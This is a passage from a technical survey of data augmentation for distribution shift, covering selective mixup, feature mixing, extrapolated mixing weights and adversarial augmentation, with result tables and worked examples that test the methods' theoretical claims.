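Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced LISA, which picks one of two rules at random for each training step:

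- Same label, different environments. A water bird photographed over water mixes with a water bird photographed over land, and the result keeps the label "water bird".
- Same environment, different labels. A water bird and a land bird, both over land, mix in some proportion, and their labels mix in the same proportion.

The probability of each rule is a setting that Yao and colleagues tune by cross-validation.

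One of their data sets shows how this weakens a spurious feature. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. In training, 80% of the low digits are green and 80% of the high digits are red. Under the first rule, every pair contains one green digit and one red one. If the mixing weight has a symmetric distribution, the mixed colours then have the same distribution for low and high digits, so colour no longer helps to predict the label. Under the second rule, every pair contains a low digit and a high digit of the same colour, and again colour does not help.

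Yao and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and environment. Besides the digits, they used bird photographs (Waterbirds), portraits of celebrities with different hair colours (CelebA), and online comments that mention different groups of people (CivilComments). Upweighting makes examples from small groups count more in training.

| Data set | ERM | Upweighting | Mixup with upweighting | LISA |
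|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 72.6% |

LISA did best in this table, but upweighting alone achieved more than three quarters of LISA's gain over ERM on each data set. The data sets test subpopulation shifts, so none of the test environments is new.

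The gains were smaller in new environments. On the tumour patches from WILDS, accuracy at the unseen hospital was 70.3% with ERM, 71.2% with standard mixup and 77.1% with LISA. The standard deviations over ten runs were 5 to 7 points. On four other data sets, LISA beat ERM by 0.9 to 3.2 points.

The tumour result does not support the idea that mixing helps by filling gaps between hospitals. The version of LISA that worked best there ignored the hospital and only required the two patches to share a label. Mixing patches with the same label from the *same* hospital reached 75.5%, which is most of LISA's improvement.

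Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's gains to learned invariance. As evidence, they tried to predict each example's environment from the network's outputs. Accuracy fell from 82.9% with ERM to 58.4% with LISA on the coloured digits, but only from 49.4% to 45.2% on the tumour patches.

LISA also provably has a lower worst-group error than ERM or standard mixup in a simple model with linear classifiers. In this model, the inputs for each combination of label and environment are normally distributed, and the label shifts the average input by the same amount in both environments. The result requires a large sample and a strong correlation between environment and label, and a second theorem extends it to certain new environments. Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so no augmentation could extend the support in this model, and LISA's advantage must come from weakening the correlation.

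### Choosing pairs without mixing them

LISA's same-label pairing would balance the colours even without mixing. If a model trained on the two digits in each pair separately, half of the low digits and half of the high digits would be green.

*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) tests how much of the gain comes from this. Its control, selective sampling, draws the same pairs as selective mixup but puts both examples into the training batch unmixed. It then drops half of the batch at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ERM must then come from the changed proportions of classes and environments.

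Suppose that a class makes up a share $p$ of the data, that there are $C$ classes, and that each example gets a partner from another class, with all other classes equally likely. The class's new share is

$$\frac12\left(p+\frac{1-p}{C-1}\right).$$

With two classes, each class's new share is always 1/2, so the pairing balances the classes completely. With three classes that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, the new shares are 42.5%, 30% and 27.5%. With very many classes, the pairing removes about half of the imbalance. Teney and colleagues prove that the pairing makes the classes more even unless they are already equal.

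They tested every possible pairing rule on five data sets where selective mixup had previously improved results, running each method from nine random starts.

| Data set | Choosing pairs without mixing | Mixing the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Large gain with the best rule | No better than the best simple resampling |
| CivilComments | Large gain with the best rule | Slightly worse than not mixing |
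| Yearbook portraits from later decades | Gain with partners from another class | Gain with partners from the same class |
| Titles of later research preprints | Gain | A further gain of similar size for all rules |
| Later hospital readmissions | Gain | A small further gain |

In the readmission data, the larger class made up 78.2% of the training set and 66.5% of the test set. Choosing partners from the other class lowered its training share to about 50%, too far below the test proportion. Combining balanced sampling with ordinary mixup pairs brought the share to 64.3%, and this combination was among the best methods with or without mixing the pairs.

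The preprint titles fall into 172 classes. Sampling the classes equally often worked very badly because they were far from equally common in the test set. By the formula above, choosing partners from other classes would remove only half of the imbalance, which may be why it helped. Teney and colleagues also trained a model on examples resampled to match the test set's class proportions. This is cheating, but the model's accuracy fit the relationship between class proportions and accuracy found in the other methods.

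If the resampling explanation is right, the methods should reduce accuracy when the test data are *less* balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues tested this by swapping the older and newer yearbook portraits, and the methods that had helped on the original task now reduced accuracy. Much of the methods' success therefore depended on the test sets happening to be more balanced than the training sets.

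Yao and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by comparing LISA with upweighting and with mixup plus upweighting, and LISA beat both in the earlier table. But neither control samples the same examples as LISA. Teney and colleagues also found that published results varied considerably even for supposedly identical methods, so they reran every baseline in their own code.

Later work mostly accepts the finding. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) agrees that resampling often comes close to mixup, but adds that mixup also improves the features a network learns. It cites *SelecMix* (2022), which also chooses the pairs it mixes and beat LISA when both methods knew the value of the spurious feature for each example. That comparison cannot separate the effect of mixing from that of resampling, because both methods do both. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) repeats the resampling explanation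 but mistakenly credits same-label pairs with balancing the classes. Those pairs leave the class proportions unchanged, and the balancing comes from different-label pairs.

Resampling only repeats existing examples, so it adds nothing to the support of the training distribution. Where resampling explains the gains, that is evidence that they come from reweighting the data rather than from wider coverage. The yearbook portraits are a partial exception, because mixing within a class helped there without changing the class proportions. But wider coverage was not enough by itself, because standard mixup can produce all the same within-class mixes and it did slightly worse than ERM.

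### FIXED and its coverage argument

*FIXED* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mixes learned features instead of pixels. One part of the network turns an input into features. A second predicts the label from those features, and a third predicts which environment the example came from. The first part is trained to make the third fail, which pushes it towards features that look alike in every environment. The method then mixes the features and labels of random pairs of examples. It also uses a large-margin loss, which keeps examples away from the boundary between classes.

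PACS is a common benchmark of seven kinds of object shown in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Networks train on three styles and are tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 81.2% with ERM, 80.9% with standard mixup and 85.7% with FIXED. On two other image benchmarks, FIXED gained 1.8 and 1.2 points over ERM. The gain was larger when body sensor data was used to recognise activities such as walking, where average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 55.0%. Adding the large margin to standard mixup raised its accuracy on PACS to 83.3%, so the margin may account for about half of FIXED's lead over mixup.

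Lu and colleagues explain the gains partly by coverage, and offer a proof that FIXED "has a larger distribution coverage". The proof measures the distance $d$ between two distributions by how differently pairs of candidate classifiers disagree on them. Let $P_1,\dots,P_M$ be the distributions of the training environments and $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ non-negative weights that sum to one. For any classifier $h$ and new environment $Q$, the error satisfies

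$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\le\lambda'+\sum_i\phi_i\,\varepsilon_{P_i}(h)+\frac12\min_{S\in\mathcal O'}d(S,Q)+\frac12\max_{i,j}d(P_i,P_j),$$

where $\lambda'$ is the error of an ideal classifier for all the distributions involved. The set $\mathcal O'$ contains every distribution whose distance from $\sum_i\phi_iP_i$ is at most the largest distance between two training environments. An earlier bound used a smaller set, in which the *average* distance from the separate environments had to stay below the same limit. The triangle inequality shows that $\mathcal O'$ contains this smaller set. A larger set may include a distribution closer to $Q$, which would tighten the bound.

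The sum $\sum_i\phi_iP_i$ is a weighted mixture of distributions, although Lu and colleagues interpret it as mixup between environments. We sample from it by picking environment $i$ with probability $\phi_i$ and drawing an unaltered example from that environment. If one hospital's slides all have a stain darkness of 0.2 and another's all have 0.8, the mixture contains only the values 0.2 and 0.8, whereas mixup can produce 0.5 by averaging a slide from each hospital with equal weights. The mixture's support is the union of the hospitals' supports, which ERM on the pooled data already covers.

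The proof would fail if the mixture were replaced with averaged inputs, because one step requires the error on a mixture to equal the weighted average of the errors in the separate environments. A classifier can be right at 0.2 and 0.8 but wrong at their average, 0.5, so the conclusion about coverage does not follow for mixup. The bound improves on an earlier one, but it applies to any classifier, however it was trained, so it can't be used to compare FIXED with other methods.

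The invariant features make it even harder to explain FIXED's performance by coverage. If the features contained no information about the environment, all training environments would have the same distribution in feature space, leaving no gaps between them for mixing to fill. FIXED could still work well if a new environment's features fell in the same region, but this would be due to learned invariance rather than wider coverage.

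### Weights below 0 or above 1

Mixing can reach beyond the hull if one weight is negative and the other is above 1. With the target $x^2$ again, examples at 0 and 2 have labels 0 and 4. A weight of 1.5 on the second example leaves $-0.5$ for the first. The new input is $1.5\times2-0.5\times0=3$, and its label is $1.5\times4-0.5\times0=6$, but the correct value is 9.

The earlier formula for the label error, $\lambda(1-\lambda)(a-b)^2$, still applies, but it is now negative and has no limit:

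| Weight on the example at 2 | New input | New label | Correct value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 36 | −24 |

Extrapolated mixes extend the support, but their labels are correct only if the target continues along the straight line through the two examples. NILE makes a similar assumption when it continues a curve along its tangent.

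Choosing two examples close together reduces the error from curvature but amplifies noise. Reaching the input 3 from examples at 1.9 and 2 takes weights of $-10$ and 11, which give a label of 7.9, closer to 9. But if each original label contains independent noise, the new label's noise variance is $10^2+11^2=221$ times as large. It is only 2.5 times as large with the examples at 0 and 2, and ordinary mixup never increases it.

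In classification, the same weights would give a mix of a dog image and a cat image the label (1.5, −0.5), which is not a valid probability distribution. Classification methods can avoid this by combining only examples of the same class and keeping their label. They assume instead that the class stays the same further along the line through the two examples. For example, the same weights combine tumour slides with darkness 0.8 and 0.2 into a slide with darkness 1.1, which is still labelled as tumour.

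### Learning the weights from gradients

Peng and Pan (2022) argue in *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* that random mixing weights are too risky outside the convex hull. Their method, FGMix, combines the learned features of examples of the same class, one from each of $k$ training environments.

The weights depend on gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which its loss changes fastest as the classifier's weights change. If two examples have similar gradients, learning from one also helps with the other. A small network scores how compatible each example's gradient is with those of the others, and higher scores become larger weights $a_i$, which are positive and sum to one. FGMix then spreads the weights out:

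$$\tilde a_i=\lambda a_i-\frac{\lambda-1}{k}.$$

The new weights still sum to one. With $\lambda=3$, the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 become about −0.37, 1.13 and 0.23, so the combination is an extrapolation. The weights 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 become about 0.08, 0.53 and 0.38, so the combination is still an interpolation. FGMix therefore extrapolates only when some examples score clearly higher than others.

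The method learns both the scores and $\lambda$. The main objective favours mixes whose loss changes little when the classifier's weights change slightly, because such flat regions of the loss are often associated with better generalisation. A second objective keeps the mixes close to the overall distribution of the training features.

On five data sets from DomainBed, a testbed for comparing domain generalisation methods under the same conditions, average accuracy was 63.3% with ERM and 65.0% with FGMix. Both methods also used crops, flips and colour changes. When Peng and Pan added FGMix's components one at a time, allowing extrapolation, with $\lambda$ fixed at 3, raised accuracy from 85.6% to 86.0% on PACS and from 48.1% to 48.8% on photographs from wildlife cameras. These gains are smaller than the standard deviations over five runs, which were 1.1 and 1.7 points with extrapolation.

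When the sketches from PACS were the unseen environment, about 22.5% of the mixes were extrapolations. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, some of these extrapolations reached the region of the sketches, which random interpolation did not cover. This is direct but weak evidence that extrapolation covers the unseen environment, because a negative weight only puts a mix outside the triangle of its own three examples. The mix may still be inside the convex hull of all the training features. Reducing the features to two dimensions can also distort distances. Peng and Pan name high variance as the main limitation, because nothing guides the extrapolation towards the environments that will matter.

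### Extrapolating whole environments

Cao and Chen (2024), in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, extrapolate from the average brightness and contrast of each environment's images instead of from individual examples. Their method, EDM, treats each training environment as a mix of the other environments and an unknown one further out, and solves for the unknown one. Suppose three hospitals have an average darkness of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the unknown average $m$ satisfies

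$$0.7=0.2\times0.3+0.2\times0.5+0.6\,m,$$

so $m=0.9$. EDM repeats this for each hospital, mixes the resulting environments, and adjusts real images to the new brightness and contrast.

EDM is a label-preserving transformation whose strength depends on how much the training environments differ. It assumes that brightness and contrast don't affect the label. EDM calculates the spread of the new environments less exactly than their averages. It adds variances where solving the equation would require subtracting them, so the new environments are more varied than the reversed mix implies.

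Cao and Chen motivate EDM with a bound on the expected error in an environment drawn at random. For $N$ training environments, the bound adds to the training error a term

$$\sqrt{\frac{L_0W+\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}},$$

and another that shrinks as each environment supplies more examples. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $L_0$ is a constant and $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, which in the theorem compares what the learner assumes about models before and after training. Cao and Chen then assume that $W$ is at most $r$, the radius of a ball around the target environment. They conclude that more environments help in two ways: by increasing $N$ and by bringing the target closer.

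The bound is of little use with three environments. With $\delta=0.05$, the term above is 1.01 even if $W$ is zero, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. With 100 environments the term would be about 0.20, but the theorem requires them to be independent draws from the same source as the test environment. A hundred recombinations of three hospitals do not meet this condition, so the lower figure does not apply to EDM.

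EDM's experiments compare interpolation with extrapolation directly. Cao and Chen added each to four existing training methods:

| Training method | PACS, original | With interpolated environments | With extrapolated environments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| DANN (invariant features) | 83.6% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Mixup | 82.3% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| SAGM (flat minima) | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.1% |

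Extrapolation improved all four by 0.4 to 1.6 points. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in four styles, it added 0.04 to 0.7 points. The largest improvement that Cao and Chen report was 5.7 points, for DANN on sketches, and 4.6 of those points came from interpolation.

### Extrapolating from many points

Mixing two examples can only produce points on the line through them. *BrokenBind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to combinations of many examples with unrestricted weights. In a two-dimensional feature space, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) can then produce any point. For example, weights of 5 and −3 give (5, −3). With enough examples, the combinations can cover the whole feature space. The remaining difficulty is choosing weights that give each new point the right meaning.

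BrokenBind takes its weights from a type of data that two data sets share. Suppose one data set pairs sounds with images, another pairs images with text, and we want to match sounds with text. BrokenBind expresses each image's features in the first data set as a weighted combination of image features from the second. It then applies the same weights to the second data set's text features to estimate the text features missing from the first. If an image's features equal 1.5 times those of image A minus 0.5 times those of image B, its estimated text features are 1.5 times those of A's text minus 0.5 times those of B's text. This is the calculation from the $x^2$ example, with text features in place of the label. It is correct only if text features depend linearly on image features.

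The program also makes a second estimate from the relation between images and text, and penalises disagreement between the two estimates. This steers the network towards learning features that fit the linear assumption better.

Huang and colleagues tested the method by using sounds to retrieve text, starting from the pretrained model ImageBind. Mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches rank near the top, was 11.4% for the original model, 12.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.3% with BrokenBind. Removing extrapolation reduced performance more than removing any other component they tested. But training included images from both data sets, so the model had to pair familiar kinds of data in a new way rather than generalise to an environment that supplied no training data.

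## Adversarial augmentation: generating inputs the model finds hard

Adversarial data augmentation alters a copy of a training example to raise the current model's loss, keeps the copy close to the original, and adds it to the training set with the original label. Rotations, colour changes and standard mixup, by contrast, don't depend on what the model currently gets wrong. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) developed adversarial augmentation in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* for training data from a single environment, where there are no differences between environments to interpolate or extrapolate.

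### Which distributions to prepare for

Volpi and colleagues start from the worst-case risk. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the source environment and $\theta$ the weights of the network. They want to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_P\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big],$$

which keeps down the loss in every environment within a distance $\rho$ of the source. This is distributionally robust training. Montasser and colleagues took the worst case over a known set of transformations, whereas here the choice of the distance $D$ determines which environments count.

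The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares densities, so it is infinite for any environment with inputs outside the source's support. Limiting it would therefore allow only reweighted versions of the source.

The Wasserstein distance has no such restriction. A transport plan, or coupling, $M$ states how much probability goes from each point to each other point. The distance is the average cost $c$ of the cheapest plan:

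$$D(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb E_M\big[c\big((X,Y),(X_0,Y_0)\big)\big].$$

In the stain example, suppose the training values are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and the cost is half the squared distance moved. One new hospital has values spread evenly over $[0.5,1.5]$, and another over $[0.9,1]$. For the first, the lowest-cost plan darkens every slide by 0.5, at a cost of 0.125. For the second, it compresses all the values into the top tenth of the range, at a cost of 0.135. The two hospitals are therefore about equally far from the training data by this measure. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 2.3 for the second and infinite for the first, because half of the first hospital's slides are darker than any in training.

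### Distance between features

Pixels are a poor basis for the cost. Moving a digit two pixels to the left can change more pixel values than adding the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Volpi and colleagues instead compare the outputs $g(\theta_f;x)$ of the network's last hidden layer, where $\theta_f$ stands for the weights up to that layer. They call this feature space the semantic space, because earlier work had found that distances there often correspond to differences in meaning. Their cost is

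$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=\tfrac12\big\|g(\theta_f;x)-g(\theta_f;x_0)\big\|^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y_0\}.$$

The last term puts an infinite penalty on changing a label. Without it, the easiest way to raise the loss would be to swap the label of an unchanged image, which would teach the network nothing about new inputs.

This term also excludes any environment with different class proportions. If half of the training patches contain tumour but only 40% of those at a new hospital do, every transport plan has to change some labels, so the new hospital is infinitely far away even if its slides look exactly like the training slides.

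When distance is measured in feature space, two images with the same features are at distance zero, however different their pixels. The network also makes the same prediction for both, so a change that leaves the features alone adds no distance but does not raise the loss either. The method therefore favours changes that alter the features, and new colours or textures appear only as a by-product.

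### One search per example

Searching over all distributions within $\rho$ is intractable, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_P\ \Big\{\mathbb E_P\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\Big\}.$$

This separates into one small problem for each training example. Choosing a distribution $P$ together with the cheapest way to reach it amounts to choosing a transport plan. If the plan moves an example from $x_0$ to $x$, that example contributes its loss at $x$ minus $\gamma$ times the cost of the move. With a hard limit, the examples would have to share a budget, but with a price they don't affect one another. The best plan therefore moves each example to its own best point, and the supremum above equals the average over the source of

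$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0))=\sup_x\Big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\Big\}.$$

Volpi and colleagues call $\phi_\gamma$ the robust surrogate loss. To reduce it, we find the maximising input $x^\star$ for each example and take an ordinary training step on $(x^\star,y_0)$. Training on these hard copies approximately minimises the worst-case objective, which links worst-case training to augmentation. It is approximate partly because the training step ignores how the weights affect the features, and hence the cost.

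### The training procedure

In the digit experiments, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current data set, with 32 examples per step.
2. Draw 10,000 examples, as many as the original data set contained. For each one, take 15 steps of gradient ascent on the pixels, $x\leftarrow x+\eta\nabla_x\{\ell-\gamma c_\theta\}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
3. Add the altered copies to the data set with their original labels.
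4. Repeat the first three steps $K$ times, then train on everything collected.

With $K=3$, the final data set has 40,000 images. A later round can start from copies made in an earlier one, so some images are moved several times. In the third round, about a sixth of the new copies have been moved three times.

The penalty $\gamma$ controls how far the copies can move from the original images. A lower penalty suits environments further from the source, but the distance to an unseen environment cannot be estimated from source data. Volpi and colleagues therefore train seven networks with different values of $\gamma$, from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, and use the most confident network's prediction for each test image. This is a heuristic, and confidence can be misleading outside the training range, as it was with standard mixup.

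### Where an adversarial copy lands

Volpi and colleagues prove two theorems about the search, both of which assume that every possible combination of feature values comes from some input. Real networks often violate this assumption because, for example, ReLU units never output negative values.

The first theorem approximates the features of the adversarial copy. Let $z_0$ be the original features. If we replace the loss with its second-order approximation around $z_0$, the quantity to maximise becomes quadratic, and its maximum is at

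$$\hat g=z_0+\frac1\gamma\Big(I-\frac1\gamma\nabla^2_{zz}\ell(z_0)\Big)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell(z_0).$$

This is a regularised Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

Consider a single feature $z$ with weight 1, a positive label, and logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. Let $z_0=1$ and $\gamma=1$. The slope at 1 is $-0.269$ and the second derivative is 0.197, so

$$\hat g=1-\frac{0.269}{1-0.197}\approx0.665.$$

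The exact maximiser solves $z=1-1/(1+e^{z})$, which gives $z\approx0.659$. A step that ignored curvature would have stopped at 0.731. The model's probability for the correct label is 73% at the original feature value and 66% at the exact maximiser, so the copy is somewhat harder but still classified correctly.

The theorem bounds the error of this approximation. Suppose that the loss has a slope of at most $L_0$ and a curvature of at most $L_1<\gamma$, and that the curvature itself changes at a rate of at most $L_2$. If the search finds the exact maximiser $z^\star$, then

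$$\|z^\star-\hat g\|^2\le\frac{L_2}{3(\gamma-L_1)}\left[\Big(\frac{5L_0}{\gamma}\Big)^3+\Big(\frac{L_0}{\gamma-L_1}\Big)^3\right].$$

In the example, $L_0=1$, $L_1=0.25$ and $L_2\approx0.096$, so the theorem only guarantees that the two points are within 2.3 of each other, but they are 0.006 apart. The bound is more useful for showing that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$ as $\gamma$ grows. At $\gamma=10$, both points are at 0.9726.

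### The surrogate loss as a penalty

The second theorem concerns the size of the surrogate loss. For a small move $d$ in feature space, the loss rises by about $\nabla_z\ell^\top d$ and the move costs $\frac\gamma2\|d\|^2$. The best move is $d=\nabla_z\ell/\gamma$. Substituting it gives

$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2=\ell+\frac1{2\gamma}\Big\|\theta_{c,y}-\sum_j p_j\,\theta_{c,j}\Big\|^2,$$

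where $\theta_{c,j}$ is the vector of final-layer weights for class $j$ and $p_j$ is the model's probability for that class.

The paper prints the coefficient as $1/\gamma$, but its penalty of half the squared distance gives $1/(2\gamma)$. The proof in the appendix includes the factor of one half, but the stated result omits it. The theorem bounds $\phi_\gamma-\ell$ by replacing $\gamma$ in the coefficient with $\gamma+L(\theta)$ for the lower bound and $\gamma-L(\theta)$ for the upper, where $L(\theta)$ depends on the lengths of the class vectors. In the one-feature example, with $L(\theta)=2$ and $\gamma=10$, the surrogate exceeds the loss by 0.0037. This is outside the printed bounds of 0.0060 and 0.0090 but within the corrected bounds of 0.0030 and 0.0045. The slip doesn't affect the algorithm, because $\gamma$ can absorb a factor of two in the penalty.

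The penalty is small when the model gives nearly all its probability to the correct class. It pulls the probability-weighted average of the class vectors towards the vector of the correct class, whereas ridge regularisation pulls all the weights towards zero. So when $\gamma$ is large, adversarial augmentation is nearly the same as ordinary training with an extra penalty, as is mixup. Its benefits could come from regularisation, even though it also creates inputs outside the support.

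However, this equivalence may not hold in most of the experiments. The theorem requires $\gamma>L(\theta)$, but Volpi and colleagues mostly used $\gamma=1$, and ten class vectors of length 1 already give $L(\theta)=20$.

### Results on digits

Volpi and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four other digit datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from American mail). The table shows accuracy with $\gamma=1$.

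| Test set | ERM | One round ($K=1$) | Four rounds ($K=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 3 points, so the gains from one round are within the noise. But among the 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$ in the appendix, every one with at least two rounds beat ERM on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN. Varying $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$ made no clear difference. At the lowest values, the penalty on distance is almost zero, so the limit of 15 ascent steps probably kept the copies close to the originals.

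Measuring the cost in feature space instead of pixel space improved accuracy on unseen digits. The method also produced gains on top of those from ridge regularisation, which suggests it does more than duplicate a standard penalty on the weights.

On USPS, all 44 combinations did worse than ERM, by between 0.1 and 3.1 points. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since the search moves towards difficult inputs and so does not explore the region close to the source where USPS lies. If that is right, the drop supports the coverage account, because general regularisation should help on nearby digits too.

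Two later reruns did not reproduce the drop on USPS. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, measured 76.9% with ERM and 77.3% with Volpi and colleagues' method. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, measured 79.9% and 80.4%. Both groups confirmed gains on the other three collections. The effect on USPS is therefore small, and its direction is uncertain.

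### Results on street scenes

SYNTHIA is a set of simulated driving scenes. The task is to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score for each class is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, and the mIoU is the mean over classes. Volpi and colleagues trained on 900 images from one location in one condition, such as a highway at night, and tested in two other locations under five conditions each. They used one round of augmentation with $\gamma=1$.

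When networks were trained on dawn images, augmentation improved the score in all ten test settings, whether the images came from a highway or a New York-like city. The average rose from 16.3% to 22.4% for the highway and from 19.3% to 23.1% for the city. With night images, the highway average rose from 13.1% to 21.8%, with a gain in every setting, and the city average rose from 18.7% to 22.2%, despite slightly lower scores in two settings. Volpi and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks trained on night images depend too much on dark scenery and that worst-case training reduces this bias. Augmentation sometimes hurt performance. With spring images of the same city, the average fell from 20.2% to 17.9%.

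In the original experiment, augmentation raised the score of networks trained on the highway in spring from 16.0% to 23.3%. When Qiao and colleagues repeated the comparison, ordinary training alone reached 35.0%, and augmentation raised this to 36.9%. Better ordinary training might therefore have produced much of the original gain.

### What counts as near, and whether the label survives

The method measures distance with features that the network learned from one environment, and these may be the wrong features. Suppose a network recognises water birds by the water. Replacing the water with land moves the features a long way and raises the loss, and the copy's label is still correct. If the network recognises the bird's shape instead, the same search alters the shape, and the copy may no longer show a water bird. The measured distance can be the same for both changes because it depends only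 on how far the features move.

The infinite cost of changing a label does not prevent this, because it fixes only the recorded label, and the image can still change until that label is wrong. If we lower $\gamma$ to 0.1 in the one-feature example, the maximiser moves from 0.659 to $-9.0$. At that point the model gives the positive label a probability of about 0.01%, but the copy still carries that label, so if the model is right, augmentation has added a mislabelled example.

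The worst-case guarantee is also weaker in practice than the objective implies. Nobody knows whether a new environment is within $\rho$ of the source, and the distance changes whenever the features do. Gradient ascent may miss the worst nearby input. The copies include images that the source would not produce, but the digit experiments don't show that these images resemble house numbers.

### CrossGrad: perturbing the environment

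If data from several environments are available, they can show which changes preserve the label. CrossGrad, which Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, trains a second network to recognise the environment $d$ of each example. It then perturbs the input so as to raise that network's loss $J_d$:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\nabla_xJ_d(x,d).$$

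The label network trains on both the original input $x$ and the perturbed input $x'$, with the same label. If the environments are fonts, the perturbation should make a letter look less typical of its font without changing which letter it is. The environment network also trains on inputs perturbed to raise the *label* network's loss, to keep it from learning information about the label.

Fonts are separate categories, but they vary along continuous features such as slant. Shankar and colleagues explicitly assume that the training fonts cover the range of these features. Under this assumption, a new font has a new combination of features or an intermediate value, but each feature stays within the range covered in training.

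Accuracy on unseen fonts rose from 68.5% to 72.6%, and on handwriting by unseen writers from 82.5% to 88.6%. When inputs were instead perturbed to raise the label loss, accuracy reached 71.4% and 86.3%, so most of the gain did not require information about environments.

A test on rotated MNIST digits shows the method's limits more clearly. The digits were rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and each angle in turn served as the unseen environment. CrossGrad matched or beat the other methods at the four middle angles, but perturbing along the label loss did better at the extremes, with 89.7% against CrossGrad's 88.3% at 0 degrees and 92.1% against 91.4% at 75. Shankar and colleagues explain that the environment network's gradient does not point towards angles outside the training range. CrossGrad therefore helps with environments that lie between the training ones, but not reliably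 with those outside their range.

On spoken commands, CrossGrad added 2.3 points with 40 training speakers, 0.9 with 100 and 0.7 with 200, but nothing with 1,000. We would expect this pattern if augmentation stood in for missing speakers. But a regulariser would probably also help less as the training set grew, so we cannot tell from these results which explanation is right.

### Pushing the copies further out

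Qiao and colleagues argue that the feature-space cost holds the copies too close to the source. Their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for looking unlike the source. It first trains an autoencoder $V$, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on source images. Images unlike the source are harder to reconstruct, so M-ADA creates copies by maximising

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\alpha\,c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)+\beta\,\|x-V(x)\|^2.$$

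The last term pushes copies away from the source in pixel space, while the middle term keeps them near their originals in feature space. M-ADA also replaces the ensemble with a single network, trained so that a step that improves performance on the source also improves it on the copies.

The new term increased the Wasserstein distance between the copies and the source from 0.032 to 0.078. Average accuracy on the four digit collections was 49.3% with ERM, 54.6% with Volpi and colleagues' method and 59.5% with M-ADA. M-ADA's accuracy fell to 55.4% without the outward push, but only to 58.7% without the penalty that kept copies close to the source in feature space, so the push mattered more. Accuracy also fell when Qiao and colleagues made the push too strong or used more than three rounds.

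They also trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted versions of its test images. M-ADA raised accuracy from 87.8% to 90.5% at the mildest level of corruption and from 56.1% to 65.6% at the most severe. The number of errors fell by about 22% at both levels, so the gain in accuracy may be larger at the most severe level simply because there were more errors to correct, not because M-ADA helps more far from the source.

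Zhao and colleagues' method, ME-ADA, adds the entropy of the model's prediction to the search, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))+\beta\Big(-\sum_jp_j\log p_j\Big)-\gamma\,c_\theta\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big).$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the new term moves copies towards inputs for which the model's predicted probabilities are close to equal. In the one-feature example with $\gamma=1$, an entropy weight of 10 moves the copy to about 0.15, where the correct label has a probability of 54%, instead of to 0.659. The entropy term also counteracts a very low $\gamma$, because entropy falls again once a copy has moved far into the wrong class.

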